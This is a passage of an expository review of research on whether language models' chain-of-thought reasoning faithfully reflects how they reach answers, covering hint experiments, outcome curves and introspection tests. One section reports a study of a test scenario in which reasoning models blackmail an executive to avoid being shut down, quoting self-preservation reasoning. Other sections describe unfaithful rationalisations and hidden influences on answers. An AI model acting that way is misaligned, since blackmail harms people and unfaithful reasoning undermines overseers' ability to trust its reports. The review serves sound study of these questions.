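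*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) proposes a stricter test. The model writes its own reasoning, and the experimenter then replaces the activations at one step with those from a version of the problem in which that step has different content. The step counts as a cause of the answer only if the answer changes to the one the new content implies. Merely disrupting the model could make the answer wrong, but would seldom produce the predicted one. A drawback is that the test requires access to the activations.

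### One question asked both ways round

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models to compare two things, for example by size, age or location, and then asked the same question with the names swapped. The correct answer is yes to one version and no to the other, so a model that answers both the same way must be wrong once. The test used 4,834 such pairs, without hints or edited reasoning, and each model answered every question ten times.

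For one pair, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each version 200 times. The Ajay River is in India, at about 23° north, and the Salar de Arizaro is a salt flat in Argentina, at about 24° south. The model correctly answered no 198 times when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, usually giving the reason that the two places are in different hemispheres. It wrongly answered no 126 times when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. Many of these wrong responses included the argument that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

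Either argument would be acceptable if the model used it both times. Comparing latitudes gives no the first time and yes the second. Rejecting comparisons between continents might give no both times, since the prompt asked for a yes or a no. But the model mostly compared latitudes when that led to no, and often rejected the comparison when it would have led to yes. This change of standard is more suspicious than the wrong answer itself.

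In the table, only the last row describes what happened. The others are invented for comparison.

| No to "Is the river south of the salt flat?" | No to "Is the salt flat south of the river?" | Arguments | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | Latitude both times | The model reasons consistently |
| 50% | 50% | Varied | The model is guessing |
| 99% | 63% | Latitude both times, but the second answer often contradicts it | Something favours "no" when the model writes its answer |
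| 99% | 63% | Latitude, then often different continents | Rationalisation, or the wording prompted a different argument |

Arcuschin and colleagues count a pair as unfaithful if it meets three criteria. Accuracy on the two versions must differ by at least 50 percentage points, which excludes guessing. The model must lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points across all questions of that type. And the model must do worse on the version whose correct answer goes against that lean. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget) to 13.49% (GPT-4o-mini).

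Their explanation therefore includes a bias towards "yes" or "no". They suggest that the type of question makes the model lean towards one answer, and that the model then builds an argument to justify it. But the same bias could act only on the final word, as in the third row. Or the order of the names could lead the model to recall different facts and reason from them to an answer it hadn't settled on beforehand.

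A pair of questions about two Indian films shows how hard it is to separate these possibilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning before it answered, correctly dated *Taal* to 1999 but gave years from 1987 to 2013 when researchers asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*. When they asked whether *Taal* came out later, it answered yes 25 times out of 25, in one case dating *Puratchikkaaran* to 1990. When they asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* came out later, it answered yes 23 times out of 25, in one case dating it to 2013.

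The question evidently influenced the date the model invented, because the model could not have favoured yes so heavily both ways if it had ignored the question when guessing the year. Either it had already settled on yes and chose a date to fit, or the phrase "released later" made a later date more likely.

Arcuschin and colleagues argue that differences in recalled facts can't explain every case, because 18% of the typical model's unfaithful pairs had a change of argument with no inconsistent facts. They are right about those pairs, but the wording could still have prompted a different argument.

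Ambiguous questions are another possible cause. The researchers estimate that about 2% of the pairs remained ambiguous after filtering, and nine of the 16 models had unfaithfulness rates below 2%. Allowing "N/A" as an answer cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 2.17% to 1.03%, as one would expect if it sometimes answered no because it rejected the question. GPT-4o-mini's rate, the highest, fell only slightly, to 12.81%, so ambiguity doesn't explain it.

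They also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B at the colon in the prompt, before the reasoning. The best probe explained about two thirds of the variation in how often the model answered yes to different types of question. This is evidence that the model leans toward an answer before it reasons, but the prompt reveals the type of question, and the probe did not predict individual answers. The researchers leave steering along the probe's direction to future work.

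### An unstated cause and an early decision

If a professor's hint leads a model to choose option B and the model's reasoning never mentions the professor, the omission doesn't show when the model settled on B. The hint may have fixed the choice before the reasoning began, or it may have made each step slightly more favourable to B, so that the model settled on B only at the end. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes this second possibility as a subtle bias that builds up mostly silently, and adds that a hint might instead change only an early or a late part of the reasoning.

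Conversely, a model that writes "the professor says B, so I choose B" has fully stated the cause of its answer, but it may have settled on B before it wrote anything.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more common on questions where the model's initial belief was weak, while answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning came mostly from questions where that belief was strong. This suggests that omitting a cause of the answer is not a sign that the model decided early. If it were, omitted causes and early decisions would tend to occur on the same questions.

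Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object even to calling an omission unfaithful, because any written account of a network's computation has to leave things out. When they sampled 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to nearly 0.9. This is weaker support than it sounds, because if all questions were alike, a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its responses would reach the same figure (1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.9).

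Their other analysis measures how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Let c be the reasoning the model writes without the hint, and c′ the reasoning it writes with the hint but without mentioning it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

direct effect = p(hint, c) − p(no hint, c),

indirect effect = p(no hint, c′) − p(no hint, c).

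Suppose p is 0.10 when the prompt has no hint and the reasoning was written without one. Adding only the hint raises p to 0.40, and swapping in only the reasoning written with the hint raises it to 0.35. The direct effect is then 0.30 and the indirect effect 0.25. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, so the reasoning helped produce the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

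Neither effect shows when the model chose its answer. A large direct effect could come from the model reading the hint again when it answers. A large indirect effect is compatible with an early decision, because reasoning written to justify B after the model has chosen it can still influence the final answer, and can also lead a model that never saw the hint to answer B.

### Testing models from outside

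Only the developers of commercial systems can probe or patch their internals, but outsiders can still test these systems with hints and reversed questions. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited the cases given to GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. When a model said it had weighed expected value, the edits changed its decision in the predicted direction 59% of the time for o3 and 88% for Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 in between. Some other edits changed many decisions, but the models didn't mention them in their explanations. The models were more likely to mention edits to numbers than edits to prose, but numbers are also easier to name.

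Stated reasons can be useful even when they are incomplete. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations generally helped other models predict its behaviour. About 7% of frontier models' explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the answer wrong, compared with about 15% for two small models.

Access to a model's internals doesn't necessarily improve such predictions. Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which prompt edits would change another model's behaviour. Claude did no better with three tools for reading that model's activations than with the transcript alone. However, the tools only read activations, and the task was to predict behaviour, not to find out when a decision formed.

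In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) combine changed prompts with access to the model's internals. They hold a response fixed, change the prompt, and compare the probabilities the model assigns to each word of that response with both prompts. They then train a module that edits the model's activations to reproduce the difference, which helps locate where the changed prompt has its effect. Activation patching can test the locations the module suggests, but only on models whose internals the experimenter can access.

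## Regenerating the reasoning from a chosen point

Regeneration measures how far the text a model is reading already determines the outcome. Unlike hints and planted mistakes, it doesn't change that text. In the guessing games, researchers regenerated a single reply. With a chain of thought, an experimenter can cut the reasoning after its first sentence, sample many continuations through to the answer, and repeat this after each later sentence. Plotting the share of continuations from each cut that reach a given answer produces an outcome curve.

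### Reading an outcome curve

The numbers in this table are invented. Three responses to three different questions all ended in option B. The table gives the percentage of 100 continuations from each cut that ended in B.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 41 | 44 | 40 | 43 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Slow rise | 41 | 52 | 60 | 71 | 83 | 92 | 99 |
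| High throughout | 97 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 |

In the first row, the fourth sentence nearly determines the answer. The earlier changes mean little, because with 100 continuations a true rate of 50% can easily give a measured rate anywhere between 40% and 60%. In the second row, each sentence contributes to the answer, but none is decisive. In the third, the question alone makes B nearly certain, perhaps because any competent reader would choose it.

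Each point on a curve is an average over the sentences that could come next:

p(prefix) = sum over next sentences s of P(s | prefix) × p(prefix + s).

In the first row, p is 0.43 before the fourth sentence and 0.97 after it. The chance that the model would write a fourth sentence raising p to 0.97 or more was therefore at most 0.43 / 0.97, or about 0.44. More than half the time, it would have written one that left B less certain than this one did. So the model had not settled on B before the fourth sentence, even if the finished text looks as though it had.

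Slow rises are easier to misread. If researchers average many responses that each jump at a different sentence, the average climbs smoothly even though no single response does. To show that an answer forms gradually, researchers need the curves of individual responses.

### Single words that change the outcome

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, computed such curves for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each position in a response, they tried up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities and used a statistical model to find abrupt changes.

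One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At first, the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Once the model had written "Mia", the continuations switched to Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. This switch is not very surprising, since the first name is part of the answer. A better example is an arithmetic problem in which the most common answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by". Either token leaves both answers possible, so a model that had settled on one of them should have reached it either way.

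Abrupt changes in the likely outcome occurred in 63% of the responses to a letter puzzle and 43% of those to MMLU questions, but in only 7% of short stories that had to finish with one of two given endings. In most responses without an abrupt change, one outcome was more likely from the start. Bigelow and colleagues compare the model with a person who mistakenly says "hole" instead of "hotel". The person would probably keep to the intended story, but a language model might change the story to fit the mistake.

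### Finishing the reasoning or answering at once

Producing a curve like this takes about a million tokens per response. Forced answering uses fewer because the model answers immediately after the cut instead of finishing its reasoning, but it measures something different.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, give an example in which the two methods disagree. They asked a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit normally takes four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 becomes 110 without a leading zero, so the answer is 19. The model first worked towards 20, and the share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 the model started converting the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. Forced answering did not detect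 this rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

An outcome can therefore become likely before the model has computed it. After sentence 13, the text led towards a calculation that gives 19, but the curve gives no evidence that the model's state already represented 19.

Scalena and colleagues used forced answering to find the "commitment boundary", the step where the model's confidence rises most. In 3,119 responses from GPT-OSS 20B to competition mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence usually rose in a jump. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, so the sample leaves out many of the cases in which the model could have had an answer from the start.

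They also altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on harder problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the reasoning up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. This comparison is biased towards showing that the boundary matters, because the first version still contains the intact reasoning that led to the answer, and the model could read the answer off it. The later text also had some influence, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

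Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that demanding an answer pushes the model to commit to one when it might have kept reasoning. Their boundary marks the point from which the model, if interrupted, would give the answer it eventually reaches.

### How much one sentence matters

To measure the importance of a sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues compare 100 continuations that follow S with 100 in which the model writes a new sentence in its place. They measure the difference between the two sets of answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the sets have the same proportions:

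D(P ‖ Q) = sum over answers a of P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)).

Here Q is the distribution of answers after S, and P is the distribution after a replacement.

The model often replaces a sentence with a paraphrase, so the result reveals little about what would happen without the sentence's content. In an invented example, 90% of continuations after S reach the answer 19. Of 100 replacements for S, 80 are paraphrases and also lead to 19 in 90% of cases. The other 20 differ in meaning and lead to 19 in only 30%. Across all 100 replacements, 78% of continuations reach 19 and D is 0.06. With only the 20 that differ in meaning, D is 1.03. Bogdan and colleagues therefore use a second network to compare the sentences' meanings, and keep only replacements whose similarity to S is below 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. If fewer than about ten remain, the estimate is unreliable.

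By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or express doubt about earlier work matter more than calculations, whereas forced answering ranks calculations highest. Both results make sense if a plan makes the calculation nearly inevitable but the model still has to do the calculation before it can give the right answer. The study covers only 20 responses to ten mathematics problems, chosen because the model solved them 25% to 75% of the time, so it can't show how often a model's answer is settled from the start.

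### Ideas that come back

A model can also leave an idea out of one sentence and write it three sentences later. *Thought Branches* measures this with what it calls resilience. The experimenter resamples from the target sentence, searches the new text for a close match, and, if there is one, cuts the text there and resamples again. Resilience is the number of rounds in which the idea reappears. A stricter version of the importance measure uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

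The researchers applied both measures to a test scenario from Anthropic. In the scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant reads that it will be shut down that afternoon and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers took 20 blackmail responses from each of four open reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points if blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes and started out equally likely. Sentences that formed a plan mattered more. The simpler importance measure had shown little difference between sentence types.

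*Thought Branches* suggests that the self-preservation sentences are more like rationalisations added afterwards than causes. They could also be redundant, because the emails about the shutdown remain in the prompt when a sentence about survival is removed. The result therefore concerns the written sentences, not any underlying motive. The researchers call it a null finding rather than definitive evidence.

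### Edits by hand and sentences the model would write

The same study tested whether editing reasoning by hand, as Lanham and colleagues did, accurately shows what the reasoning does. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or another reason to pause into the model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. Some were handwritten, and others came from other models or from the same model's reasoning elsewhere. For comparison, they sampled many next sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

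Inserting handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. In the text immediately afterwards, the model ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4% of the resampled ones. On mathematics problems, it ignored 9.2% of the handwritten sentences and 32.3% of the resampled ones, so hand edits may be less misleading there.

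All the candidate sentences follow the same prefix, so the model is in the same state before each one. If the outcome changes after a resampled sentence that expresses doubt, the change must come from that sentence and whatever the model computes while processing it, not from an earlier hidden difference. With a person, an earlier difference could explain the change, because choosing the occasions when they voiced doubt would also select occasions when they already felt it.

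### Following a hint through the text

Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions it. *Thought Branches* traces where in the reasoning that influence enters. The researchers gave the distilled R1 model MMLU questions with a note that a professor favoured a wrong option. They found 40 questions on which the hint made that option at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a response that chose the option without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first i sentences of that response's reasoning, and sampled 100 continuations for each i.

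The share of responses that chose the hinted option usually rose gradually as the researchers supplied more of the reasoning, with no single decisive sentence. The rise was also gradual for individual responses, so it isn't just an effect of averaging. The word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less frequently in the hinted reasoning. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the reasoning is real but the hint biases many small choices in it.

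The gradual rise shows how strongly the reasoning text alone pushes a model that has never seen the hint, but not when the model that did see it chose its answer. That model could have settled on the professor's option immediately and then written an argument that revealed it only gradually. Regenerating from the same cuts with the hint left in would help to test this. If the curve started near 100% with the hint but climbed slowly without it, that would mean the hinted prompt had settled the answer before the reasoning began. A slow climb in both cases would support nudging. The selection rule required a rise of only 10 points, so the hinted prompt may have left the answer quite open on some of the questions.

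### Decisions about whether to refuse

In some tasks, very little reasoning is needed to fix the outcome. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave four open reasoning models a mixture of harmful and harmless requests and recorded whether they refused. For each request they sampled eight chains of thought, cut each one at several points, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of refusals at a cut, their measure of disagreement is the average of

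4q(1 − q),

which is 0 when all the responses agree and 1 when they split evenly.

After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. An average of 0.2 could mean that responses split about 95 to 5 for every prefix, or that they split evenly for one prefix in five and were unanimous for the rest. The argument has a further gap if the model must respond straight from the cut, because it could consistently refuse at 20% and consistently comply at 100%.

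Ri and colleagues also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off, sampling 32 responses each way. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where it changed, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The agreement is weak evidence of an early decision, because many requests probably have an obvious right response. A probe at the first token of the reasoning predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95 across the models. Its text baseline used only the first word of the reasoning, not the request, so the probe may partly reflect how clear-cut the request was.

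The strongest evidence comes from places where the reasoning seemed to change direction. Between 15% and 34% of the chains of thought swung at least once between leaning towards refusal and compliance. The researchers sampled 100 final responses before and after each swing. In roughly three quarters of swings, at least 95% of the responses sampled beforehand already agreed. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the responses. The outcome was therefore usually settled even where the reasoning seemed undecided.

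### The words or the state behind them

An outcome curve shows when the text so far makes an outcome likely. It can't show whether that outcome comes from an internal plan or from the model rereading what it has written as it goes, because in ordinary regeneration the same words always produce the same internal state. To distinguish the two, an experimenter has to change the state while keeping the words the same.

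Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, combined outcome curves with steering in Llama 3.2 3B. One question concerned a book sold at a 3% profit. The model wrote that it would "calculate the loss", and at the word "loss" its continuations shifted from the correct answer to a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well up to that word and almost never afterwards. The written word seems to have had more influence than the steering, though the steering may also have been too weak. They also steered every later token, and their main steering analysis used only four questions.

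They also trained probes to predict the outcome curve. A probe on Llama's own activations had an error of 0.11, and a probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, given the same text, had an error of 0.19. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. Most of what the probes could predict was therefore available from the text itself. The Llama probe's lower error might reflect a decision inside Llama, or just that Llama's activations carry more information about how it tends to continue a text.

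A model's stored activations can carry information that the visible words do not. In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model summarises blocks of its reasoning, and later tokens can read the summaries but not the original blocks. The activations for each summary were computed while the model could still read the block. When the researchers recomputed them from the prompt and summaries alone, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, although the summaries' wording was identical. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) describes models that read a fact in the prompt and store a conclusion at later punctuation marks and line breaks. When the fact was changed, updating only its own activations hardly affected the decision, because the later ones still held the old conclusion.

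The same approach could extend the hint experiment. An experimenter would again place the hinted reasoning after a prompt without the hint, but in half of the runs would also replace the activations at those words with the ones from the hinted run. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of continuations choose option B with the hint in place, 55% with the words alone, and 85% with the words and the copied activations. The words would then explain part of the hint's effect, and the copied activations would explain most of the rest.

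The copied activations might still contain only the hint and not a choice of B, in which case the model would use the hint when it answers. To check whether the activations also shaped the argument, the experimenter could take the reasoning written after the patch, remove its final answer, and give it to an unpatched model to see whether that model answers B more often than it does when given reasoning from the unpatched runs.

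## A model's own report that it meant what it said

A much simpler test would be to ask the model whether it meant what it wrote. Such reports have a poor record. Assistants have claimed to have chosen secret numbers when they hadn't, and steered models have given reasons for answers that the steering produced. But a report could still reflect what happened inside the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether a model's claim to have meant a word depends on its state before that word. Lindsey was also the first author of the couplet study in Haiku.

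### Putting "bread" in the model's mouth

Lindsey gave the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and told it to say immediately what word it thought of. Lindsey then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's turn (a "prefill"). When asked whether they had meant to say the word or had said it by accident, models typically said it was an accident.

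A model could give that answer just by reading the conversation, since bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting. To find out whether earlier activations also matter, Lindsey steered the model with a direction that stands for "bread", a method called concept injection. The direction was the model's state just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", minus the average state for 100 other words. Lindsey added it to the activations at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word, and left the text unchanged.

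With the injection, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to accept the word as intended and made up explanations for why the word had come to mind. In the "bread" example it called its explanation bizarre and backed away from it, but in another example it stood by its explanation.

Lindsey measured the apology rate, the share of trials in which the model called the word accidental or unintentional. Each test used 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified the replies. If the model first said it meant the word and then backtracked, the reply didn't count as an apology.

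| Condition | Effect on apologies in Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|
| No injection | Baseline |
| Matching concept, injected before the word | Fewer apologies, within a limited range of layers |
| Matching concept, injected into the later question | No similar reduction |

Lindsey also injected a random, unrelated concept before the word, to check that the effect depended on the concept matching the word and not just on injecting something. The matching concept still produced a reduction compared with this control.

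The study covered nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and versions trained to avoid refusals. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and many of the others showed a smaller one. Lindsey shows the sizes in charts but doesn't give exact figures in the text. Each model's result is its largest reduction over five injection strengths and a range of layers. With only 50 trials per setting, the best of many settings will look good partly by chance, so the small effects in the weaker models are not very convincing.

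An apology shows only a limited amount because the question let the model say either that it meant the word or that the word was an accident, when someone else had written it. A model that apologises for a slip is also wrong about who wrote the word.

### An earlier intention or a better fit

Lindsey's interpretation is that the model compares the word with its earlier predictions of what would come next, which remain in its activations from before the word. Lindsey calls these predictions "intentions" and suggests that certain attention heads check whether the word matches them.

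The injection may instead have made the word seem to fit. Adding "bread" to the model's activations would make it process the sentence about the painting as partly about bread, so "bread" would be a reasonable response. The model could then judge that the word fits without using anything it treats as its own intention, just as it could judge another speaker's word.

Both accounts predict that the concept must match the word and be present before it. Adding "bread" to the later question wouldn't make the painting sentence seem to be about bread, so that control doesn't distinguish the two accounts. The injected direction doesn't either, because Lindsey recorded it when the model was about to talk about bread, so it may contain both the topic and a readiness to say the word.

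The layer at which injection works best provides a hint. In a related experiment, Lindsey used the same prompt but let the model answer for itself. Injecting a concept about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 worked best for getting the model to name the concept and still copy out the sentence. Injection at that layer did not reduce apologies for a prefilled word, and the reduction instead peaked at a layer slightly past the middle.

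Opus 4.1 could apparently be in a state that would lead it to say "bread" and still call the word an accident. If the model were checking what it had been about to say, the injection that best produced the word should also have made it accept the word. Perhaps the check uses an earlier layer, where the network represents the sentence's topic but hasn't yet settled on a reply. The comparison is rough because the two experiments scored different things.

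A more direct test would keep the injection but present the conversation as another assistant's, then ask the model whether that assistant had meant to say the word. If the model answered yes just as often, it would be judging whether the word fit.

### Noticing an injection without knowing what it was

Most follow-up work has used another question from Lindsey's paper, in which the model is told that a researcher may inject a "thought" and is asked whether it detects one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

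In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated this with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it.

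That kind of alarm can't explain Lindsey's prefill result, because the result depended on injecting the matching concept. But a model may find it easier to check a visible word against its earlier activations than to name what those activations contain, much as a person can recognise a name they couldn't recall. So it might accept "bread" because of its earlier state even if it couldn't have reported that state unprompted.

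Lederman and Mahowald also showed a steered model a conversation with another model and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other model. At many layers, the steered model said yes about as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. At the remaining layers, it said yes more often about itself, and in an earlier version of the paper they took this gap as a sign of direct access to internal states. They lost confidence in that reading when longer first-person prompts also lowered the detection rate, which suggested that prompt length had caused much of the gap. With a short third-person prompt, a gap often remained, but it was smaller.

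In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with some concept, without directly altering their activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when given the option of reporting manipulation through the prompt, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injected thought. This supports the idea that they respond to something unusual, whatever its source.

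### A real pathway from state to report

The models' reports are not just a habit of saying yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces part of how Gemma3-27B detects an injected concept. Some late features, which the paper calls gates, push the model towards answering "No", and an injected concept activates many earlier features that suppress them. When the researchers reset the most important gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The model named the concept mostly through other mechanisms in later layers.

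This pathway signals only that something is off, which is much less information than "I intended this word". It may also play no part in the prefill experiment, because Lindsey found that judging a prefilled word and detecting an injected thought were most sensitive to different layers.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also discusses an objection that Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing, which is that an intervention may produce a correct report without involving the state the report is supposed to describe. Morris and Plunkett consider the question about injected thoughts the strongest existing test against this, because the concept "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection. The prefill experiment lacks that protection because the "bread" direction is closely connected to the word "bread", so it could make the word seem appropriate without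 creating any intention to say it.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a later answer can depend on an earlier state. The researchers fixed the wording of the first exchange in a conversation, steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed that exchange, and removed the steering before asking the model about it. Any effect on its answer had to come through the activations stored for that exchange.

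With a plain question, injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a transformer can access its earlier states, injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Part of this increase may reflect general uncertainty, because injection also shifted some answers to confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 percentage points.

The model still couldn't identify what had been done to it. With the same document, its accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was 70% when the prompt truthfully described changes to its activations and 84% when the prompt falsely described fine-tuning of its weights. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the injected concept may persist and influence the answer without the model recognising it as a feature of its own state.

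Together, these studies make it plausible that the model's acceptance of "bread" depends on stored activations, as Lindsey argues, but they give little support for calling those activations an intention that the model consults. The better-fit account requires only that the model compare a word with its context, which a network trained to predict text should already be good at.

### When models notice words they didn't write

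Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, studied more ordinary prefills in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, without changing any activations. They collected harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games, and kept those where a model gave the same answer to seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option, either in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in an earlier turn. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone else.

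Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged text it had written itself. With more explicit prompting, it flagged as many as 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It often returned to its usual preference without flagging anything. When the insertion was in its reasoning, the model moved away from the inserted position in 48.6% of cases.

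Flagging inserted reasoning and resisting it depended on different cues. Models were less likely to notice an insertion that imitated their own style. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual choice.

In longer programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every transcript, including most of its own successful work. Hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally inserted also affected the answers.

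An outside reader could use all these cues. The experiments don't show the internal mechanism, so a model may combine these cues with information only it has. But a claim of authorship that changes with success or formatting is poor evidence that the model remembers producing the text.

Evidence from other tasks is divided on whether models know things about themselves that an observer couldn't learn from their behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour. It did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues, however, found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

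### A report can depend on the past and still be false

Opus 4.1's claim that it meant to say "bread" depends on its activations before the word. The claim is false, because Lindsey supplied the word. The earlier activations may have favoured "bread", but they didn't produce it, and advance commitment would require that they had.

Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires a report to be both accurate and grounded. A grounded report is one that would change if the state it describes were different. The claim about "bread" meets only the grounding requirement at best. Singh and colleagues add that even a reliable and grounded report needn't involve self-monitoring. For example, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a threshold could be right every time.

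For rhymes and answers, the question is usually whether the model planned a word that it certainly did write. How far its claim should change our minds depends on a ratio:

P(claims to have planned it | planned it) / P(claims to have planned it | chose it at the last moment).

Suppose a model judges whether it planned a word by how well the word fits, and claims to have planned 95% of the words that suit their context. A rhyme suits its line whether the model planned it or found it at the last moment, so the probability that the model claims to have planned it is about 0.95 in both cases. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 1, which makes the claim almost useless as evidence. "Bread" was an easy case because the word was so odd, but endings that look planned do fit their context.

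### Invented reasons in people

People also give sincere but mistaken accounts of their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Lederman and Mahowald see a similar pattern in their models, which detect that something has happened and then generate a plausible account of what it was.

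The closest human counterpart to a prefill is a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, reported in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photos of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter secretly handed participants the photo they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to details found only in the face they had rejected.

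Those participants' explanations contradicted a real choice they had made, whereas Opus 4.1 had not chosen "bread", and its claim agreed with an earlier state that Lindsey had altered. In both cases the explanation fit what the participant or model had been given.

An experimenter can check a model's report by regenerating the reply from just before "bread", with and without the injection, and counting how often the word appears. The same check is impossible with human participants, because nobody can return them to the moment before they chose a face.

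## From a settled ending to a goal

A server that locks in a secret number before a guessing game has fixed the ending, but it isn't pursuing that number, because it would do nothing to bring the game back if it went off course. Evidence that a language model settled on an ending in advance is therefore not enough to show that it has a goal.

### What an intention does

Bratman (1987), a philosopher of action, described intentions by their role in planning. People can't weigh every option when they act, and they have to coordinate what they do now with what they and others will do later. So they settle some questions early. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) gives the example of intending to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday.

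That intention settles whether to fly. Bratman won't reconsider unless something relevant changes, and sometimes not even then, because reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans. The intention also guides his search for means, since he now has to get to the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet a friend then, which leaves a cab or a bus.

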